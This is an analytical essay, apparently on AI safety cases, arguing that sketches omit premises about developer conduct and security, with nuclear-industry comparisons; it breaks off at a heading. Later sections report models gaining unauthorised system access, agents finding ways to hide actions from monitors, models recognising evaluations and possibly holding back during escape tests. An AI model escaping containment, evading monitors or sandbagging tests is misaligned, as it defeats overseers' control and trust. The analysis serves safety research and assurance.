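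An acknowledgement shows that someone read a draft or discussed the ideas, but not what they said. None of this is evidence that a developer's employee asked for a premise to be removed. But it does make the "developer" and "non-developer" groups less separate than the comparison requires, since people in both could have picked up the same sense of what a sketch should contain.

There is also evidence that the sketches are independent. The lead authors differ, and most of the 28 people worked on only one sketch. The sketches also handle the premise differently. Balesni and colleagues merely assert it, while Clymer and colleagues check their deadline against a simulation. Authors who had copied an omission would probably have omitted the premise in the same way. It seems fair to count the four sketches as roughly two independent observations, which gives a ratio of 9 to 1 on the invented probabilities.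 That is still some evidence against a purely commercial explanation, though the ratio depends on a guess about the overlap as well as on the probabilities.

### What later authors took from a 2024 framework

The sketches also have a common ancestor. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its four authors worked at three universities and the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit, and Clymer wrote most of it. They sorted arguments into four types:

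- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one with the existing safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. Later authors treated the list somewhat like a programme of work. In their debate paper, Buhl and colleagues place the cyber template under inability and a sketch by Korbak and others under control, and they describe the scheming report as touching on trustworthiness. They present their own as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, a type they call alignment. Every item on the list concerns what an AI system can or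 will do, so authors could complete the whole programme without writing about what the developer will do.

The 2024 framework contains more than these four types of argument, however. It has six steps, in which the developer defines the system and the planned deployment, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting, divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part and then assesses the risk from the parts acting together. The four types of argument are for the last two steps. The framework's examples of assumptions that need justifying are that the weights "are secure from human actors" and that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. Clymer and colleagues also define the system broadly enough to include people, such as the contractors who review flagged outputs, as well as the protocols for changing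 a deployment.

The security premise was therefore in the source, but several later authors left it out, which copying cannot fully explain. They presumably preferred to build on the four types of argument because each raises questions that an AI research team can work on, whereas securing weights is mostly a job for other specialists. Copying better explains why they omitted the developer's own conduct, because the source's two example assumptions are about thieves and customers, and neither covers whether the developer will keep its commitments.

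Feakins and colleagues document an idea that spread this way. The 2024 framework recommended that reviewers examine a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report, a multi-government review of the science, then cited the recommendation. According to Feakins and colleagues, the designers of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected them. If a recommendation can spread without the objections to it, an omission probably can too, and would be harder to notice.

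Anthropic's three sketches may not be an independent developer observation either. Clymer and colleagues thank Roger Grosse for feedback on their 2024 framework, and Grosse later wrote the sketches, according to the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*. The framework had already discussed control and interpretability, the subjects of two of the sketches, as sources of safety arguments.

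### Authors trained in AI research

Most sketch writers appear to come from AI research, and they may look for hazards inside the model because that is what they have learned to do. If so, they would leave out organisational premises even if good evidence existed, a regulator wanted them and nobody stood to lose by including them. Authors trained in safety engineering should then be more likely to include these premises.

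*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), co-written by the safety assurance researcher Ibrahim Habli, calls for cases that cover the whole system and its context from both technical and "sociotechnical" perspectives. The latter includes the people and organisations around the technology. Habli also co-wrote the critique by Feakins and colleagues, so the critics overlap too, and these two papers are not independent support for the safety engineers' view.

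Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise sketch writers for concentrating on the moment of deployment. A typical sketch argues that a system is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers base their safety argument on the decisions they made throughout an engine's design, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin at the start of development and continue until the system is retired.

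That would bring the organisation into the argument. Managers would have to show how they weighed a risky new design before anyone built it. A "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and a hazard log would record each danger and who has to act on it. A reviewer could then check whether those people had done what the log required, which a written emergency protocol does not show.

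Feakins and colleagues also report a reason for omission that the six sketches do not give. They read a 2025 paper by Hilton and others at AISI as implying that arguments from organisational and training culture are relevant only to systems with low capabilities. They suggest that the opposite may be true, because the more powerful and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation running it. Hilton and his co-authors may have thought that a good culture is too weak a reason to trust a dangerous model. That would be a sensible reason not to make culture the main argument for safety, but it would not justify dropping the premise that staff follow the protocol, which an argument about a highly capable model still needs.

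The founding papers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this track record doesn't support AI safety cases if they borrow the name but none of the working methods. The inference is sound, but the sketches do borrow some methods, including the notation. Goemans and colleagues modelled their template partly on earlier ones for self-driving vehicles and consulted Robin Bloomfield, who had co-written those.

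Evidence that the sketch writers knew about organisational hazards weakens the training explanation. In August 2024, before any of the four sketches appeared, AISI wrote that a safety case would need evidence about "organisation within the AI company". Clymer had co-written another 2024 paper that, according to Goemans and colleagues, surveys both operational and technical evidence that could support a safety case. Training might still have affected which hazards the writers found interesting enough to spend months on, but that claim is weaker and harder to test.

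The safety engineers' own example also fits the training explanation poorly. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards, a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims and a model that helps to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they divide the controls into development, deployment and post-deployment. This covers far more of the system's life than the cyber template does. But as they describe it, the argument has no separate branch on whether the developer keeps its commitments, and they draw their evidence from the existing AI safety literature, mostly technical work on training, filtering and monitoring models. They call the example basic, and a full version might look different. Still, it suggests that people trained in safety engineering do not automatically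 include the developer's conduct in a sketch, at least when the available literature is mostly about models.

### Sketches as building blocks

The sketch writers can answer much of this criticism by saying that their papers are partial by design. Goemans and colleagues call templates possible "building blocks" for a full safety case, and their diagram includes several out-of-scope claims to show where their template would fit. They also doubt that the older safety case literature transfers well to frontier AI beyond its basic method. In a November 2024 post about the template, AISI said that a full case for a current system might also argue that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and that relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. The institute promised future research on what else full cases would need.

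This is a fair defence of any single paper, since a study of aircraft brakes isn't usually expected to cover the airline's management. It also partly answers the complaint about deployment, because Balesni and colleagues write that a comprehensive case against scheming must cover training, testing and use inside the company, though their own sketch is less comprehensive.

Partial design explains why each sketch omits something, but not why they all omit the same thing. If the authors had chosen their blocks without a common preference, one of them would probably have started with the developer's conduct by now. They evidently preferred technical blocks, and that preference needs its own explanation, whether it is difficulty, training, the fact that nobody asked for other blocks, or the sequence they took from the 2024 framework.

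The building-block idea also assumes that authors can write the pieces separately and join them later. In the cyber template, an organisational block would have to fit inside the branch on novel attacks. If that block showed that the developer often hesitates to take a model offline, the authors would have to rewrite the branch. Feakins and colleagues object similarly to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others.

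If the omissions are by design, they should shrink when authors move from hypothetical systems to real ones. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) offers some evidence that real systems change what authors see. It discusses Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, and the work exposed important constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. That fits the view that sketches are incomplete because they are sketches, but it would fit equally well if their authors had never been inside a company's release process and did not know what to ask.

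If the reply is right, somebody will also write the missing block eventually. Feakins and colleagues list 11 papers and posts with named authors and, judging by the titles, none is mainly about the developer's own conduct. The closest is a proposal by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research for a national security incident regime. The list stops at 2025 and its compilers call it illustrative, so an organisational sketch may exist elsewhere. Anyone who writes one will have to decide what could count as evidence that a company keeps its promises.

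## Why evidence for organisational claims is hard to produce

Claim C2.1 in the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, put slightly more strictly, is that the developer will restrict the model within one month of a warning. For that to happen, someone has to recognise the warning, someone with authority has to decide to act on it, and staff have to carry out the decision. A developer can show fairly easily that its staff could carry out such a decision. It is much harder to show that anyone would make it, because it would lose the company money.

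### Policies and drills

A written policy records what the developer intends, or at least what it was willing to put in writing. It can still be useful evidence if it names the person who can restrict the model and defines when the month begins, and a policy that omits these details is evidence against the claim. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. A developer may also change its policy after making the safety case and before the warning comes. The index urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

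Staff may also not know what the policy commits them to. In 2003, fuel overheated during cleaning at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary, severely damaging 30 fuel elements. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) reports that personnel were unaware of relevant commitments in the safety analysis. The analysis also showed that the water could boil within nine minutes of a loss of cooling, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had challenged the design.

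A shutdown drill tests a company's ability to shut down much more than its willingness. It provides evidence of whether staff can reach the right people, cut off access and tell customers in time, and a company with no working off switch would fail. But an executive who approves a shutdown in an exercise loses no revenue and no users to competitors.

Drills may also teach lessons that are too narrow. *Organizational Factors in PRA* (Peters, Morrow and colleagues, 2019), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory, contrasts practising for specific scenarios with practising general habits, such as checking several independent instruments. A developer that has rehearsed its response to a leaked jailbreak may be no better prepared for a slow rise in suspicious use.

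The nuclear industry has studied rehearsed behaviour closely. The NRC lecture *Human Reliability Analysis* lists two studies, from 2014 and 2016, that compared predictions of human error with the performance of crews in simulators. But the performance of control-room crews is poor evidence of whether the plant's owners would give up a month's income. An AI developer could run a test closer to the real decision by cutting off some paying customers for a day, though few developers would volunteer to do this.

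### Past response times

The developer's record on earlier warnings is better evidence than a policy, because it shows what people did when something was at stake. The difficulty is that there are so few cases. Suppose every warning has the same chance p of a late response, and the developer has responded on time to n warnings in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest value of p that fits this record is given by:

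(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Ten prompt responses in a row are compatible with a developer that is late 26% of the time. To bring that figure down to 2%, the developer would need 149 in a row. Peters and colleagues give US industry figures for motor-operated valves, which failed to open or close 554 times in 725,900 attempts, but nobody has a comparable record for companies restricting profitable models.

A developer could lengthen its record by counting every routine fix to a filter, but these fixes cost the company little, so even a hundred quick ones are weak evidence that it would withdraw a product. Averages can also mislead, because the danger lies in the rare response that takes longer than the roughly three months allowed by the misuse case's simulation. A developer that typically responds in ten days could still spend six months arguing about the one important warning.

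The record also depends on when the time limit begins. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining in places. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe years of warning signs, including clogged air filters and deposits on the lid that workers could not fully remove. The plant's own investigators found that staff had put the symptoms in too low a category and treated them without looking for the cause. If a plant never classifies a problem as serious, the deadlines for serious problems never apply. Likewise, the month in C2.1 begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so a reluctant developer can identify it late and still keep a perfect record.

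Comparisons between developers would have the same weakness. One plant in the valve data recorded 14 failures in 3,844 attempts and another recorded 1 in 11,639, a rate more than 40 times lower. Peters and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting practices, as well as performance, can cause such differences.

### Audits and outside verification

Auditors can deal with part of the clock problem by looking for warnings that the company did not log as warnings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that they examine release gates (the checks a model must pass before launch), how staff escalate concerns, and who can override a control. Their sources could range from organisation charts to interviews. To test C2.1, an auditor could compare the date an employee first raised each problem with the date the company recorded a warning.

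However, internal auditors work for the company, and they can only examine decisions it has already faced. If none of the past year's warnings called for a major sacrifice, even a thorough audit will cover only warnings that were easy to act on.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent outsider assess whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. The difference matters for C2.1 because a company that had promised only to consider restricting a dangerous model could consider doing so, impose no restrictions and still pass a compliance review.

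Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third-party audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Such access would remove much of the company's control over what the auditor sees. They describe four assurance levels, and the higher levels give more confidence in the findings.

In late 2001 the NRC was preparing to order the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down by December for a full inspection. The operator supplied further information and won approval to wait until mid-February, so the reactor ran for several more weeks with a badly corroded lid. The NRC agreed to the delay even though it had the legal power to close the plant. A reviewer who enters an AI company by invitation has much less leverage.

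### Surveys and reporting channels

Staff often know things about their managers that auditors do not, and surveys are one way to collect that knowledge. Peters and colleagues report on a 2010 safety culture survey by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. It drew 2,876 responses from 63 sites, a response rate of 48%. Sites with better scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in 2011 (a correlation of −0.27) and less need for extra oversight (−0.30). The link with the regulator's findings on human performance (−0.12) was not statistically significant.

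So the relationship was real but weak. Squaring the correlations shows that the survey scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in shutdowns and 9% in oversight. Peters and colleagues add that this was a single study and does not establish cause and effect. AI researchers could hardly repeat it, because there are too few frontier developers. With five companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

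Questionnaire answers can also mislead. Eskandari, Haghparast Ghomesheh and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture*, point out that employees' psychological states often influence questionnaire results, and they propose an index based on audits. At an AI developer, many of the people answering may own shares in the company.

A protected reporting channel lets an employee pass on a warning that a manager would prefer to ignore, so it can affect whether the company recognises the warning at all. The number of reports, the obvious measure, is hard to interpret because no reports could mean that there were no problems or that nobody trusted the channel. At Paks, staff had not reported delays in opening the cleaning tank for earlier batches of fuel, so a count of reports would have made the plant look healthy. It would be more useful to know how long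 a complaint took to reach someone who could act on it, and what happened to the career of the person who made it.

### Scores for AI developers

Recent assessments of organisational claims at AI companies have relied heavily on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 50% for its risk culture and 75% for its "speak-up culture". The first score is based on a line in xAI's framework about surveying employees, but the survey concerns their views on future AI capabilities and benchmark results. The second is based on two sentences promising anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. Because both scores depend only on what xAI wrote, a company whose staff were afraid to speak up could have earned them.

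The Future of Life Institute has also surveyed companies directly, but the companies control how much they reveal. The survey in its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) included 16 questions on whistleblowing policies. Its *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025) show that a company could choose "Prefer not to answer" and skip the whole whistleblowing section, or say that it had a policy but kept it private. One company explained that its private policy "Only applies to xAI employees", while OpenAI linked to a public policy.

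The institute is aware that a company's culture can differ from its policy, and in 2026 it advised Meta to bring its culture into line with its whistleblowing policy. But to test C2.1, a reviewer would need the dates of warnings and of the decisions that followed, which the company would have to provide.

### Pressure, drift and self-assessment

Even a complete set of these records would leave some problems that more effort could not easily fix. One is that exercises cannot reproduce the financial pressure on decision-makers. The Davis-Besse investigators noted that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety, but everyone in an exercise knows that the plant will still be earning money afterwards.

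Organisations also change. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a cycle in which people become vigilant after an incident and slowly relax until the next one, so evidence that a developer gathers in the months after a scare will tend to make it look more vigilant than it usually is. Other weaknesses stay hidden until somebody needs the procedure that doesn't work. A review of 48 events at US nuclear plants found human error among the root causes of 37. Of the 270 errors in those events, 33 involved the programmes that plants use to find and fix problems, and all 33 had lain dormant before the event. Twelve of these were failures to correct a deficiency that the plant already knew about. The review shows that known problems can go unfixed in a closely regulated industry, but not how often plants fix them on time, because it covered only events in which something had gone wrong.

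Finally, the organisation under assessment writes the safety case. It also writes the policies, runs the drills, keeps the logs and usually chooses the auditor. This is a smaller problem for claims about a model, because an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test, whereas nobody can rerun a company's past decision to see whether it would make the same one again.

### Attempts to put a number on the organisation

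Engineers have been trying for decades to include organisations in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the standard method for estimating the risk of a reactor accident. The analyst lists combinations of failures that would damage the core and estimates how often each would occur. For a combination that needs an initial fault and two failed pumps, the frequency is:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initial fault, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each pump fails. Multiplying them assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000. But if one badly trained team maintains both, the second pump might fail one time in ten when the first has failed, and both would then fail together once in 1,000.

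Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can account for shared causes of failure among similar components, but an organisational problem can also cause dissimilar components to fail. Ghosh and Apostolakis cite an event in which poor prioritisation led to failures in both a boiler and an unrelated valve.

The Work Process Analysis Model was a 1990s attempt to correct for such links. Analysts scored how closely two failures were related, for example giving 1 if they involved the same work process and 0 if not. Experts then judged how much each organisational factor mattered, and the analysts used the scores and judgements to raise the probabilities of the later failures in each combination. In a preliminary case study, the estimated frequency of core damage doubled. Core damage is so rare that nobody could check the new figure against a plant's own accident record.

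Another method, the omega factor, drew more directly on data. It splits a component's failure rate into an inherent part and an organisational part:

λ = λ_I + λ_O

Its developers studied ten years of event reports on one type of safety pump at several plants. They attributed 75% of the events to organisational factors such as weak procedures or training, which makes λ_O three times λ_I. This is closer to measurement, but somebody still had to judge from each report whether the organisation was to blame, and the plants had written the reports themselves.

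A third attempt modelled how a plant's programmes affect its risk over time. The model matched relationships that other experts had already assumed, but real plants did not collect the data needed for a stricter test. Ghosh and Apostolakis concluded in 2005 that there was no consensus on how to include organisational factors and that doing so might be impossible. In 2019, Peters and colleagues still called the problem a "long-standing grand challenge".

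Later researchers have looked for better data. In *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors* (2019), Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues used software to help extract causal relationships from academic articles, industry procedures and regulatory standards, then updated the estimates with event records from a particular site. Their case study covered one organisational factor, training, at a nuclear plant.

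*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of two emergency generators over 40 years in 12-hour steps. In the simulation, cracks grew in a metal coupling while staff inspected and repaired it. The chance of a poor repair contributed far more to the uncertainty in the result than the physics of the cracks did. Data for validating such a simulation directly are "generally unavailable", so the team calculated bounds on their estimate and compared those with criteria set in advance.

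These examples mostly concern routine work such as maintenance and training, which happens often enough to leave records. Even for this work, validation is still weak after about 30 years of effort, so a sketch writer could reasonably decline to assign a probability to an executive's decision.

The models can still help sketch writers account for shared causes of failure. Clymer and colleagues separately support the claims that the red team is honest and that the developer acts promptly, but one commercial pressure could undermine both. If each claim fails 5% of the time, both fail together in 1 in 400 cases when the failures are independent, and in up to 1 in 20 when the same pressure causes both. A sketch could note this link without any data.

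### Blank evidence boxes

This history does not fully explain why the sketches omit conduct, because they include technical claims that also lack good evidence. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank for the stability premise. They do the same for their claim that, if debate training settles on the wrong result, the main reason will be that the models avoided strategies that training would have rewarded. They call this claim "mostly a hunch" but still include it in the diagram. If the purpose of a sketch is to find gaps in the evidence, a premise that nobody can support deserves more space than the others.

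The misuse case is similar. In four places, the only evidence Clymer and colleagues list is the phrase "Expert assessment". It supports, among other things, the claims that the test requests resemble those of real attackers and that the risk model's assumptions are conservative. They acknowledge that some of those assumptions are false, but think all of them can be made conservative.

Clymer and colleagues could have written "Expert assessment" under C2.1 too. A specialist in corporate governance could estimate the chance that a given company would act within a month, much as nuclear experts judged organisational factors for the Work Process Analysis Model. The estimate would be weak, because an expert on executives would have little beyond anecdotes, whereas experts on attackers at least have test results. The safety case should therefore label it as poor evidence, but it would still be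 better evidence than the developer's policy, which Clymer and colleagues cited instead.

Missing evidence alone therefore does not lead authors to leave out a premise. The authors named the organisational premises as well as the technical gaps, but did much less work on the organisational premises.

### Gaps the authors could fill themselves

The debate sketch fits the weaker form of the tractability explanation well, in which authors spell out only the gaps that their own research could fill. Buhl and colleagues say that writing the sketch gave them ideas that became the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. Their colleagues could work on the gap about stability, but finding out whether the developer follows its protocol would be a job for an auditor or a sociologist, and the institute's alignment researchers had no obvious way to start on it.

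Some claims about people can be tested experimentally. Buhl and colleagues devote several claims to the errors of human judges, expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case, and want research on how many judges to use and of what type. That research is closer to psychology than to computer science, but they can do it by running trial debates. An institute cannot run a similar experiment on how a company behaves when it loses a billion dollars.

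Research by outsiders also fits, though less well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at Australia's national science agency and the University of Ottawa, none of whom wrote any of the six sketches. They reviewed 112 studies, a few of them not about AI, and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring in operation and to governance actions, which they criticise as a weakness. Yet every example they give of their own types of claim is about what the AI system is or can do. As software engineers, they may have kept to what they could study, or they may have picked up the habit from the literature they reviewed.

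Some evidence counts against the weaker form. Goemans and colleagues call for research on a more systematic way to address defeaters, which would cover D2.2 (developers' incentives against withdrawing a model) as well as the technical ones, so they did not entirely confine themselves to their own specialism. The developers' sketches are stronger evidence against it. Anthropic's staff could in principle have measured how long their company took to respond to past warnings, or interviewed the people who make release decisions, and no outsider could do either without permission. If authors include the gaps they are able to fill, Anthropic's sketches should have said more about conduct than the others, but they did not. AI researchers wrote them about an imaginary company, which may be enough to explain this. Reports on real models are a fairer test because their authors can use real records.

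New sketches would also help test this explanation. The paper on compliance reviews came out in May 2025, the same month as the debate and misuse sketches, so those sketches could hardly have built on it. Later sketches can, and they can also draw on the work on internal audit and the proposals by Brundage and colleagues. If specialists in auditing or organisational research wrote a sketch around D2.2 and left blanks for what they could not yet show, the weaker form of this explanation would look right. If they had these methods and still left out the developer's conduct, the cause would more likely be that nobody had asked for it or that somebody preferred not to know.

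Even if the weaker form is right, it doesn't establish how much evidence about a developer's conduct a serious attempt could produce, and none of the six sketches contains such an attempt.

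## Security claims: evidence that exists but is partial or secret

A company's security is easier to test than its willingness to lose money. A developer can pay people to break into its systems, record how far they get and repeat the exercise after each fix. Yet the sketches contain about as little on security as on the developer's conduct, when they should contain more on security if missing evidence were the main reason for omissions.

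A sketch that takes security for granted usually relies on three separate claims: nobody steals the weights, no insider removes the safeguards, and test environments contain the model. Each claim involves a different attacker (thieves, employees and the model itself), so evidence for one may not support the others. For example, a data centre that keeps out every foreign hacker may still have an employee who can switch off a filter.

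### Theft of the weights

The usual measure of weight security is a five-level scale by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, from the 2024 RAND report that two of the sketch teams cited. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
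| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Each level names a class of attacker, so an author can state which attackers the premise covers. Anthropic's security standard similarly lists the attackers it covers: criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* nevertheless gives Anthropic 10% on one criterion, because the company sets no quantitative threshold for its security measures to meet. Without a threshold, it is hard to say what test result would count as a failure.

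Outsiders mostly learn about developers' actual security levels second-hand. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". It also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. These accounts agree fairly well with *Security*, an earlier talk published by FAR.AI, which estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere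 between levels 2 and 3. The speaker added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere".

Penetration tests, in which people try to break in with permission, give more specific evidence. Thezvi's *AI #192* reports that in October 2026 testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack messaging system through weaknesses in other companies' products. This is good evidence about the messaging system, but it doesn't show whether the testers could also have reached the model weights.

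No test can rule out a past theft that went unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but victims have reasons not to disclose thefts. TIME's *Exclusive Report* on a 2025 study of data centre security describes an attack in which intellectual property was stolen from the AI data centre of an unnamed top US technology company.

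How strongly a lack of reported thefts supports a claim of security depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has stolen a developer's weights, and that a theft would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing lowers the chance of a theft only from 10% to about 7%.

Developers also cannot measure their resistance to a determined state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. No developer can hire a comparable team to test its defences. The draft standard is meant to give developers the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Until then,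 a careful safety case author should assume only that weaker attackers will not steal the weights.

### Insiders who could remove safeguards

An access audit can establish how many people can change a safeguard, whether one of them could do it alone, and whether the logs would show it. Thiergart and colleagues want two-person authorisation for critical operations on the most sensitive models and deeper vetting for staff with more access. An auditor could test the two-person rule by asking an employee to attempt a harmless change alone. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has begun requiring its most sensitive models to train and run only on computing clusters with strict access limits.

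Safeguards can also be missing without anyone intending harm. rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters on dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale in its title and reports that a few contractors on the same platforms obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access had lasted several weeks before an outside tip brought it to light. Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights.

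A developer could probably have found the filter gap by regularly sending a few forbidden requests through every platform and checking that the filters blocked them. That evidence is easy to collect, and a safety case could include it under the claim that safeguards stay in place. The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues makes that claim but includes no similar evidence for it.

An audit reveals much less about what a trusted employee intends to do. In March 2024 US prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks* (2024) reports that the thefts are believed to have begun in 2021, at least two years before the indictment, at a company with an established counter-espionage programme. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough for level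 5 without government help.

An audit also does little when the company's leaders remove a safeguard themselves. If the chief executive orders staff to turn off a filter and a second executive signs the order, the log shows an authorised change. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic has recommended that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the CEO. A developer could require the board's approval for such changes, but the premise would then depend on the board being willing to refuse. That is an organisational claim, and it raises the same difficulties as showing that a company would withdraw a profitable model.

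### Containing the model

Containment is the easiest of these claims to test because the developer controls both the attacker and the target. The developer can instruct its strongest models to break out of a test environment, and can repeat the exercise as often as its budget allows.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI used its own agents to look for ways out of its training systems, having cut most of those systems' internet connections after the Hugging Face incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that was still connected. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary, which says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".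 This wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or conspicuous. OpenAI now includes such tests in its safety cases, but has also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Outside testers have also examined part of the system. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A safety case that cited this review would therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the fixes, although the evidence of the flaws would be independent.

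Other organisations sometimes run the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and traces them to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave models live internet access and told them which systems were out of bounds. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. A containment claim based on tests of the developer's own sandbox would not cover any of these incidents.

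### What thirty clean tests show

Suppose that n independent attempts to break in or out all fail, and that each had the same chance p of success. The equation for a developer's record of prompt responses, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, applies here too. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Thirty clean attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 10%, and 300 with up to 1%.

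A 10% success rate per attempt gives attackers about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To keep the chance of any success in m real attempts below 5%, the success rate p must be no more than about 0.05/m. Showing this takes around 60 clean tests for each real attempt, or 600 for ten attempts. The tests must also be independent, and thirty attempts by one team with the same few ideas may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent tests.

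Even 600 clean tests would be weak evidence about a stronger attacker, because p is specific to one attacker and one system. If a weakness takes a skilled team six months to find, thirty testers with a week each will almost certainly miss it. The 10% bound will be correct for another tester with a week, but a state team with a year will probably get in. Adding more one-week testers would lower the bound without making the state team less likely to succeed.

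The assumption that p stays the same fails when attackers adapt. Attackers who learn from each failure have a better chance the next time, and they can wait for a software update to introduce a new weakness. Clymer and colleagues add that safeguards may become less effective after release as the number of adversaries grows.

A model may also know that its containment is being tested. Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised evaluations and behaved differently. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's concern that this may happen more consistently than researchers believe. A model that waited for a real opportunity to escape would pass however many tests were run. Telling the model to try to escape helps, because success then counts as doing the task well, but a model could still hold back on purpose.

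Physical limits are better evidence against strong attackers. Thiergart and colleagues propose restricting how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights, so that theft is difficult even if other defences fail. In an invented example, copying two terabytes of weights would take about half an hour at one gigabyte per second. If the hardware allowed only 50 kilobytes per second, it would take about 15 months, however skilled the attacker was. An inspector could measure that limit directly. The limit would still have to cover every way out, including the encrypted drives that staff would carry between sites, so the argument would also depend on the claim about insiders.

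### Secrecy as a separate cause

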